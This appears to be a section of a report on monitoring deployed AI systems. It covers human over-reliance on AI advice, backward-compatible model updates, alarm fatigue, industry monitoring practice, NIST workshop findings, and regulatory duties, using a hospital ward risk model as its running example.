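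People often fail to notice in time that a system's advice has become worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which 100 participants chose a move, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80 to 20 percent after the twentieth of 30 trials. The share of good final moves fell from 70 percent in the ten trials before the change to 21 percent in the next five, and recovered to only 33 percent in the last five. The participants' first choices showed no comparable decline, so most of the decline in final moves came from following the advice.

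Liu also reanalysed experiments in which a few pieces of advice were wrong. The last row of the table adds the result from Jabbour and colleagues.

| Task | Participants | Right without advice | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 non-experts | 51% | 34% |
| Diagnosing skin conditions | 223 dermatologists | 51% | 44% |
| Planning trips | 258 online participants | 47% | 46% |
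| Treating respiratory failure | 259 clinicians, of whom 125 saw wrong advice | 62% | 50% |

The damage from over-reliance ranges from almost nothing to 17 points, so no single figure fits every system. Resisting wrong advice also has a drawback, since the people in the art experiment who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

The dermatologists' results suggest how much drift a team can tolerate. According to *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 7. These effects cancel out when 70 percent of the advice is right, since 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7. In the experiment, 19 of 24 pieces of advice (79 percent) were right, so the net gain was about one point. If the model's accuracy fell by ten percentage points and the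 dermatologists kept reacting in the same way, they would be more accurate without it.

Not every experiment finds that people trust machines too readily. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined radiologists who gave second opinions on mammograms. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from AI as if it came from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8 percent, against 85.0 percent with a colleague) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

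### Whether warnings and confidence displays help

A general warning about reliability seems to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. A favourable reliability figure may not be enough either. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment whose participants knew the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. They would probably have done better by copying it, since they were right only 49.8 percent of the time after seeing its answers and 48.8 percent after also seeing explanations, although their confidence had increased.

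Showing users how confident the AI is in a particular answer has had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence helped people accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones, whereas displaying its past performance did not. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI partners, found that confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched to the AI's answer, while the quality of the explanation made a large difference. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low displayed confidence made users more cautious, so they agreed with the AI less often and took longer over a diagnosis. The paper also reports a small drop in performance, probably because users accepted high-confidence answers without examining them critically.

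More detailed displays can seem to improve people's reliance on an AI merely because people agree with it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four displays for an AI that combines several kinds of data. Users relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8 percent of decisions when they saw only its overall advice, and in 66.9 percent when they also saw explanations and the advice from each kind of data. However, they were no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The AI was right in 75 percent of trials, so a user who accepted all its advice would have scored 75 percent, and agreeing with it more often was enough to raise the score.

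Older studies had pointed to these difficulties. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) showed people a score based on how much an input differed from the training data. People trusted low-scoring results less and were less willing to act on them, but willingness to act does not measure whether a decision is right. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites a finding by Chiang and Yin that people relied on a model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. If users don't notice on their own that a case is unfamiliar, they need a monitor even more.

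Seeing results for themselves may help people more than any display. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reviews a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of advice more than the AI's stated confidence. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to a language model's accuracy within a few rounds when they learned the correct answer each time. In practice, people mostly ask about things they don't know, and they may learn the correct answer late or never.

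A hospital that monitors its model already collects these answers and could share them with the nurses. For example, it could tell a nurse each month which of her patients with low scores later deteriorated. The feedback is less dependable for patients with alerts, because an alert that led to successful treatment looks like a false alarm.

Judging their own performance more accurately may not be enough to improve people's decisions. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems, some of them after a tutorial on judging their own performance. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. The tutorial's estimated effect on accuracy after wrong advice was –1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval –8.9 to +6.0), so a moderate benefit remains possible.

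### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

After an update, what users have learned about a model may no longer be true. The retrained ward model missed fewer patients overall, but it missed three in ten of those recovering from surgery, up from one in ten. Nurses who had learned to rely on the score after operations would now be relying on it where it had become worse.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define a compatibility score for such updates. It is the share of cases the old model $h_1$ got right that the new model $h_2$ also gets right:

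$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}.$$

The old ward model caught nine of the ten surgical patients and the new one catches seven, so compatibility for this group is at most 7/9, or 0.78. The old model caught 75 of all 100 deteriorating patients, and compatibility for the whole group could be as high as 73/75, or 0.97. As with miss rates, the team has to calculate compatibility for each group separately.

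Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI helper recommended answers and was right 80 percent of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead choose a calculation that was always right but earned nothing. Players could avoid the losses by learning which objects the helper got wrong, such as blue squares.

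After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the helper's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. Players did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. Otherwise, until they learned the new pattern of errors, they did worse than players whose helper had stayed at 80 percent.

The payments explain much of this. A player who knows exactly when the helper is wrong earns on average 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per round before the update and 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents after it. Accepting a single new error costs 16 cents, as much as the update gains in 80 rounds, and only 75 rounds remained. The penalty was deliberately high to represent high-stakes work, and with a lower penalty, the update might have raised earnings. But nurses may take much longer to adjust, because unlike the players, they don't see the result of every decision immediately.

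Incompatible updates seem to be common. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit risk and death in hospital. Every model was more accurate with the larger data set, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. *MUSCLE* (2024) found the same problem in language models, where the rate at which correct answers became wrong exceeded 60 percent in some updates. These reversals were more common when the overall improvement was small.

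Developers can reduce new errors by changing how they train the model. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for errors on examples that the old model got right. If $L$ is the usual training loss and $y$ the correct answer for input $x$, the new loss is

$$L_c = L(x, y, h_2) + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbb{1}[h_1(x) = y] \cdot L(x, y, h_2).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the old model was right and 0 otherwise, so an example the old model got right counts $1 + \lambda_c$ times as much as one it got wrong. In their tests, a moderate increase in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but a large one could reduce it a lot. The hospital should also tell nurses which patients the new model handles differently, because calling it "more accurate" would encourage them to rely on it more for every patient.

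### Too many alarms and too much silence

People who receive many false or unimportant alarms respond to them less, an effect known as alarm fatigue. In the worked example with 30 percent false flags, a user who ignored every flag would be right in 87 percent of cases instead of 85.3 percent, so ignoring a poor monitor can be sensible. But the habit may persist after engineers improve the monitor, or spread to other alarms on the ward that sound the same.

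Users rarely reacted to warnings from the chatbot tested by Ding and colleagues, possibly because the warnings were so frequent. Under the chatbot's thresholds, 103 of the 144 steps required a warning, and a message that is on the screen most of the time gives users little information. The study had no group that saw fewer warnings, so it cannot test this explanation.

The ward can reduce the number of alarms without making the monitor less sensitive. Because the model computes a score every hour, one unfamiliar patient could trigger 24 flags a day. The software could show one flag, with the reason for it, until something changes, and sound an alarm only when a nurse has to act before her next round.

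The absence of a flag can also mislead users. In the worked example with 5 percent false flags, unflagged guidance is right in 0.7995/0.905, or 88.3 percent of cases, barely more than the 87 percent without a monitor. If users without a monitor follow the guidance but correct one in five of its errors, they are right in 87 + 13/5 = 89.6 percent of cases. If they get the monitor and stop checking unflagged guidance, this falls to 87.55 percent.

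The evidence for such false reassurance is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that missing AI prompts, as well as wrong ones, can mislead radiologists in experiments, but that nobody has established how often this causes harm in routine practice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's results. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper suggests this may be passive reassurance.

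A display can at least avoid adding to the problem by stating what the monitor checked. For an out-of-distribution detector, "similar to past patients" is more accurate than a green tick, which suggests that the guidance is right. The display should also show when the monitor is not running. If a blank space can mean either "nothing unusual" or "not checked", a nurse may assume that nothing is unusual when the monitor has crashed.

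### The privacy cost of monitoring users

To find out whether people rely on a system appropriately, an organisation has to record what they do. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians disagree with the AI, record their reasons, and regularly test how well they perform without it. These records would help a hospital notice over-reliance or a loss of skill, but they would also identify individual staff, such as a nurse who ignored an alert before a patient died. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring users raises ethical questions even when it is legal and the users have agreed to it.

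Fear of blame could distort the data. A nurse who expects questions whenever she overrides the score may stop overriding it, and the hospital would then mistake the high agreement for trust. Reporting results by ward instead of by name reduces this risk, but the nurses on a two-person night shift are still easy to identify. The hospital should decide beforehand who may see individual records, how long it will keep them, and whether managers may use them in disciplinary cases.

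Asking users directly intrudes less, but it takes time. Ding and colleagues asked for four ratings and a decision to accept or reject after each response. On a ward with 25 patients and hourly scores, four ratings per score would come to 2,400 a day. Rao and colleagues list the burden on users as an open question in monitoring. A short questionnaire for a random sample of scores would be more practical, though it would miss rare cases.

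### Information for users, managers, assessors and the public

A nurse needs to know whether she can rely on the model's score for a particular patient, and what to do if she can't. She can't learn that from a chart of the model's error rate over the past year, which may be why displaying past performance had so little effect in *Engaging with AI*. The ward's manager does need the chart, because she has to decide whether to restrict the model or switch it off.

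An assessor needs to be able to verify where evidence came from. *TrustOps* (2024) proposes an extension of DevOps in which each step, from writing code to operating it, produces authenticated evidence of what happened. With this evidence, an assessor could confirm that the hospital runs the same model that the testers examined, and could give the corresponding claims in the safety case more weight. The nurse benefits indirectly because unsafe versions are less likely to reach her, but she cannot determine from a signed test report whether tonight's score is right.

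The public rarely sees a system's individual outputs, so it has to judge the organisation behind the system. Waymo, for example, claimed to be safer around school buses than human drivers. Parents in Austin could not judge that claim from a count of violations alone. They would need to know what share of stopped buses Waymo's cars pass and what share human drivers pass. A company that publishes only favourable averages may gain trust it does not deserve. If it also publishes its failures and the restrictions it imposed in response, people can better decide how far to trust it.

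## What organisations monitor in practice and what regulators require

A hospital can tell its nurses which patients the model missed only if somebody has kept the model's scores and the patients' outcomes. Many organisations do not keep these records. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 188 practitioners in which most models in use had no monitoring. Teams that did monitor mostly watched the model's inputs and outputs. Little of the evidence on practice comes from trains, cars, aircraft or hospitals, so it is only a rough guide to what happens there.

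### What teams record

Naveed and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Seventy percent had dealt with problems in a running system, such as falling accuracy, slow responses or security violations. Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still checked by hand because the tools were too complicated or did not suit their work. Respondents found it hard to choose alert thresholds and complained of extra work and alert fatigue.

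Of the 91 respondents, 63 came through social media and direct messages, and 28 through a paid survey platform. About a third lived in Pakistan, and two thirds worked in teams of at most ten people. The survey shows that these problems occur in many places, but its percentages cannot be generalised to hospitals or railway companies. The closest evidence for such organisations is a study, also cited by Naveed and colleagues, based on interviews with ten people about safety-critical systems. The interviewees were unsure which checks to run and found too little technical guidance on monitoring in safety standards.

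*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines in more detail what teams record. It draws on seven group discussions in which 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail talked through real incidents.

| Recorded information | Example | Sessions, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
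| Summary of the predictions | Share of positive predictions | 6 |
| Summary of the inputs the model received | Share of missing values | 5 |
| Actions taken on the predictions | How often the system intervened | 4 |
| Outcomes | Share of customers who bought something | 4 |
| Running of the model | Time to reply | 3 |
| Expected range for the correct answers | Between 4 and 6 percent positive | 2 |
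| Rule that turns predictions into actions | Version of the settings in use | 1 |

Only one session mentioned a record of the decision rule. On the ward, this rule is the risk score above which the software alerts a nurse. If someone raises this score without recording the change, the hospital may mistake the additional missed patients for drift.

The counts have two limits. Leest and colleagues asked open questions instead of going through a list, so a team may record things that nobody mentioned, and two of the sessions took place at the same bank. They also cite a survey in which 77 percent of respondents had either no monitoring tools or ones they had built themselves. This figure combines two very different situations, since a team with its own tools may monitor well.

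Other researchers have examined code instead of asking people. Nirujan and colleagues describe a study of 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanations. Even these projects mostly logged training results and technical settings, and rarely logged how the model performed for different groups. A second study, of 53,925 open-source projects, found that tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for detecting drift. Neither study relies on people's descriptions of their own work, which can be too favourable. However, many open-source projects are never put into use, and companies usually keep their monitoring code private.

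### What the NIST workshops found

The widest collection of practitioners' views is the report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026. In spring 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops. It lists 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting of NIST's AI consortium. These add up to 216, although Rao and colleagues also give the total as over 250, with about 200 from outside government. They reviewed 87 papers as well, and sorted statements from the papers and workshops into six categories of monitoring:

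| Category | Question | Possible example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of deteriorating patients it misses |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Scores that arrive late |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and useful to people? | Share of alerts that nurses read |
| Security | Is it protected against attack and misuse? | Attempts to alter patients' readings |
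| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Use on children, for whom it has no approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Cuts in nursing rounds at hospitals that use it |

The main gap is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods. Participants did not know which quantities to measure, what to compare them with, or how large a change should lead to action. They also wanted better ways to share incidents, and pointed out that current incident collections rely heavily on news coverage. These collections are therefore more likely to include a failure that injures somebody in public than a slow decline in a system's performance on a hospital ward.

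One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" How often a safety-critical system needs to be checked depends on how quickly harm can occur and how quickly evidence becomes available. For example, a shuttle's runtime monitor has to check every camera frame, but a hospital that learns of 100 deteriorating patients a month gains little from recalculating its model's miss rate every minute.

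A workshop quotation can show that at least one person has met a problem and how it arises, but it cannot show how common the problem is. The organisers asked about gaps and barriers, so participants had little reason to describe monitoring that works well. One participant could also contribute several statements. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are close to the spoken words but not exact.

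The mix of participants also affects the counts. At the consortium meeting, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems, though they could choose more than one role. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature excerpts. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject, but a different group of participants might have raised other topics. Estimating how many hospitals lack a drift monitor would require surveying a random sample of them.

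NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, presents the findings as a basis for further research. The findings do not require anyone to monitor a system.

### What researchers study and seldom test in use

Published methods are a poor guide to practice because few of their developers have tried them in a working organisation. The literature review by Naveed and colleagues covers 136 sources on monitoring, of which 100 are academic and 36 are other material such as company blogs and product documentation. It excludes large language models. The monitoring described in these sources most often covers model performance, data drift and anomalies.

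| Evidence offered | Share of the 136 sources |
|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment, simulation or academic case study | 52.9% |
| Proposed solution without evaluation | 23.5% |
| Evaluation in industry or with practitioners | 13.2% |
| Conceptual framework, experience report or opinion | 10.3% |

The 13.2 percent amounts to 18 sources. Some of these are surveys of practitioners, so fewer than 18 had tried a monitor in real use. Companies may have tested their products privately, but readers cannot judge unpublished results. Nearly 70 percent of the sources from outside formal publishing mention no limitations, compared with 32 percent of the academic sources.

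Safety gets less attention outside universities. Preventing safety violations made up 17 percent of the reasons for monitoring given in academic sources and 8 percent of those given in other sources. Only one of the 36 sources from outside formal publishing listed reduced safety risk as a benefit of its method.

Recovery after an alarm gets even less attention. Only one of the 136 sources lists measures such as the average time to restore service or how often a team returns to an earlier model. A hospital could therefore find many methods for detecting that its ward model has got worse, but almost none for tracking how long patients remain exposed to the worsened model.

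These figures count publications and depend on which ones the reviewers included. For example, Naveed and colleagues excluded papers that only present a new drift detector, so their figures understate the amount of research on drift.

Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies on putting principles such as fairness, safety and accountability into practice. Their table of subjects and development stages has 34 entries for deployment, 30 for monitoring and only one for labelling data. Human oversight appears less often than accountability or compliance, and none of the studies deals with environmental effects. The studies include the SMIRK safety case, which its developers tested in a simulator, and the railway pipeline from safe.trAIn, which has not run a full cycle on a train in service.

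When Nirujan and colleagues first decided which full texts to include, their reviewers' agreement was only 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They settled the disagreements by discussion, but the low score shows how unclear the boundaries of the subject are, and another team might have selected different studies.

### Why monitoring is hard to sustain

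Even a hospital with a good method may not have all the data it needs in one place. The ward model's scores may be stored on the supplier's computers, the alerts in the nurses' call system, and the outcomes in the patient records. To calculate the miss rate, someone has to match all three for each patient. Leest and colleagues report that practitioners often have to match such data by hand and ask other teams what happened.

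Missing log records can make a model appear to perform worse than it does. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate and the model alerts the nurse to 75 of them. If the alert log has lost the records for 15 of those 75, the measured miss rate rises from 25 to 40 percent. The hospital may then start retraining the model even though the fault is in the log.

Suppliers often cannot see how customers use their models. The company that trained the ward model may never learn that the chest clinic closed, or that managers now use the score to allocate beds. The hospital may not know which data the supplier used to train the model or when the supplier installed a new version. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of both problems. Some staff also use AI services through personal accounts, so their employer may not know there is anything to monitor.

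Privacy law and contracts can prevent a hospital and its model supplier from sharing what they know. Logs may contain personal data, and removing names does not always make patients anonymous. If only one patient on the ward had a rare operation on a particular night, the time and diagnosis in the log could identify them. Sending the supplier monthly totals reduces this risk, but the supplier then cannot examine the individual cases that the model missed.

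Monitoring also requires money and expert time. Suppose a hospital runs 17 algorithms, as many as the Mayo Clinic monitors in radiology, and a doctor spends ten minutes on each of 100 cases per algorithm every month. The reviews would take 283 hours a month, almost the workload of two full-time doctors. Workshop participants also said that customers may be unwilling to pay for monitoring, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents that make them look bad.

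Because many people are involved, each may expect someone else to act. Participants asked who should monitor a system, who should repair it and who was allowed to act on a finding. A supplier may assume that the hospital checks the scores, while the hospital assumes that the supplier will call if something is wrong.

### Dividing the work among supplier, maker and operator

Suppose one company (the model supplier) trained the ward model, a second (the system maker) builds it into the alert software, and the hospital (the operator) uses the software. A workable division of tasks gives each party those for which it has the information and the power to act.

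Only the hospital, as the operator, sees the patients, so it should keep the scores, alerts and outcomes, review a sample of missed cases, and tell the maker about changes such as the closing of the clinic. It also needs the right to stop using the model immediately, without asking either company, because patients may be at risk during any delay.

The system maker should own the safety case and set the thresholds for its indicators. It can also combine results from many customers. If ten surgical patients deteriorate in each hospital every month, a single hospital needs ten months to collect 100 cases, while a maker with 20 similar hospitals needs about two weeks. The maker can warn all its hospitals if the model performs badly on patients who have had surgery, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

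Each hospital still needs its own chart, because combined figures can hide a local problem. If the model misses 13 percent of deteriorating patients at 19 hospitals and 25 percent at the one beside the closed clinic, the average across all 20 is only 13.6 percent.

The model supplier should tell the maker what the training data covered and where the model is known to be weak. It should announce every new version in advance, keep the old one available and help investigate failures. The supplier rarely needs patients' names to investigate, as long as all three parties use the same case number.

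A contract can set deadlines for each party under this division. For example, the hospital could have one day to report a suspected fault, and the maker three days to answer. If the maker did not answer in time, the hospital would withhold the score for the affected patients. The EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with most suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the maker needs.

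A shared registry can take on some of the monitoring that small hospitals cannot afford. Nirujan and colleagues describe Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology registry that monitors imaging software at multiple facilities. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, with identifying details removed, and the registry compares them with the software's results. Local staff can then examine the disagreements. The extracted diagnoses are only a substitute for ground truth, since both the radiologist and the language model can be wrong.

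Waymo both develops its driving software and operates the cars, so it has fewer gaps of this kind, but outsiders depend on Waymo for nearly all the data. The Austin school district could count violations independently because its buses had their own cameras.

### What the law requires

Legal duties also assign responsibility. Some require a company to collect data, some to report incidents and some to intervene. The table compares the EU AI Act, the US rules for medical devices and UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering.

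| | EU AI Act, Article 72 and related articles | US medical-device rules | UN Regulation No. 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Adopted; duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | In force | In force since January 2021 |
| Duty to collect | The provider must follow a written plan and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | The manufacturer must record and assess complaints; the FDA can order a surveillance study for some devices | The manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents caused by the active system |
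| Duty to report | Serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases | Manufacturers normally have 30 days for deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Critical incidents go to the authority that approved the vehicle type |
| Duty to intervene | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules; the operator must suspend one it has reason to consider a risk | Most recalls are voluntary; the FDA can order one if serious harm or death is reasonably probable | The manufacturer must have a process for closing safety gaps and updating vehicles |

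The EU's Omnibus of 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Article 72 does not apply directly to cars and trains, but the EU will take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors.

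Regulation No. 157 is also narrower than the term "automated vehicle" suggests, since it was not written for robotaxis. In January 2026 a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems. The draft has its own rules for in-service monitoring and reporting. The United States has not joined the UN agreement underlying these regulations, so Waymo's cars in Austin are subject to American rules.

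The duties apply very differently to the ward model. When the chest clinic closes, the model misses 12 more of every 100 patients who deteriorate, without any alarm or computer failure. Article 72 comes closest to requiring someone to look for this decline, because the provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including appropriate accuracy. Under the US reporting rules, the decline would lead to a report only if someone suspected that the software had malfunctioned or contributed to a death or serious injury, and a nurse who received no alert may have no reason to suspect this.

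US law does not generally require manufacturers to track a model's error rate after release, although the FDA can require monitoring for a particular device. The FDA's change control plans let a manufacturer make approved types of repair more quickly, but they do not by themselves guarantee that anyone will notice when a repair is needed.

Collecting data protects patients only if someone acts on the result. A company could follow its monitoring plan, chart the rise in the miss rate from 13 to 25 percent and still spend months discussing it. The legal duty to correct or suspend the system matters here, but none of the three sets of rules gives a general error rate at which a system must be stopped. The maker has to set that limit in the safety case, and the hospital should know it before using the model.

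A duty to intervene is equally weak without data. An operator in the EU must suspend a system if it has reason to think the system is a risk, but a hospital that never compares the system's scores with outcomes may never find such a reason. The duties to monitor and to intervene work best when the monitoring plan states which result requires which action and who must take it.

### How generative systems strain these practices

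Generative systems, which write text or create images, make both the measurements and the limits harder to define. The same input can produce different outputs. Suppose a language model summarises a patient's notes for the next shift and has a 5 percent chance of leaving out a dangerous allergy each time. If testers run it 20 times on the same notes, there is still a 36 percent chance ($0.95^{20}$) that every summary includes the allergy. The hospital also has to store the summary the nurse saw, because repeating the request may not reproduce the mistake.

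Open-ended systems are also harder to monitor. The ward model only computes a risk score, but nurses could ask a chatbot to summarise notes, translate instructions or suggest a dose. Each task has different errors and consequences, and the hospital may have tested the chatbot only on summarising notes. Rao and colleagues note that it is not possible to tell reliably from usage records what a user was trying to do. Frontier AI laboratories also monitor their own agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for unauthorised actions.

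Because experts cannot read every output, many teams use a second language model as a judge. Its errors can distort the results. Suppose 2 percent of summaries contain a serious mistake, and the judge catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the correct summaries. The share it flags is

$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.7\%.$$

If the true rate of mistakes doubles to 4 percent, the judge flags 8.4 percent of summaries, a rise of only a quarter. An update to the judge could produce a similar rise even if the summaries were no worse. If the new version flags 7 percent of correct summaries, it flags 8.7 percent of all summaries.

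This is a realistic concern, because Nirujan and colleagues cite a study in which a judge's verdicts changed when researchers only rearranged the prompts and examples. A hospital can guard against such changes by testing every new version of the judge on a fixed set of summaries that doctors have already checked. If the set contained 1,000 correct summaries, the hospital would expect about 70 false flags from the new version instead of 50, and would know to adjust its threshold before using it.
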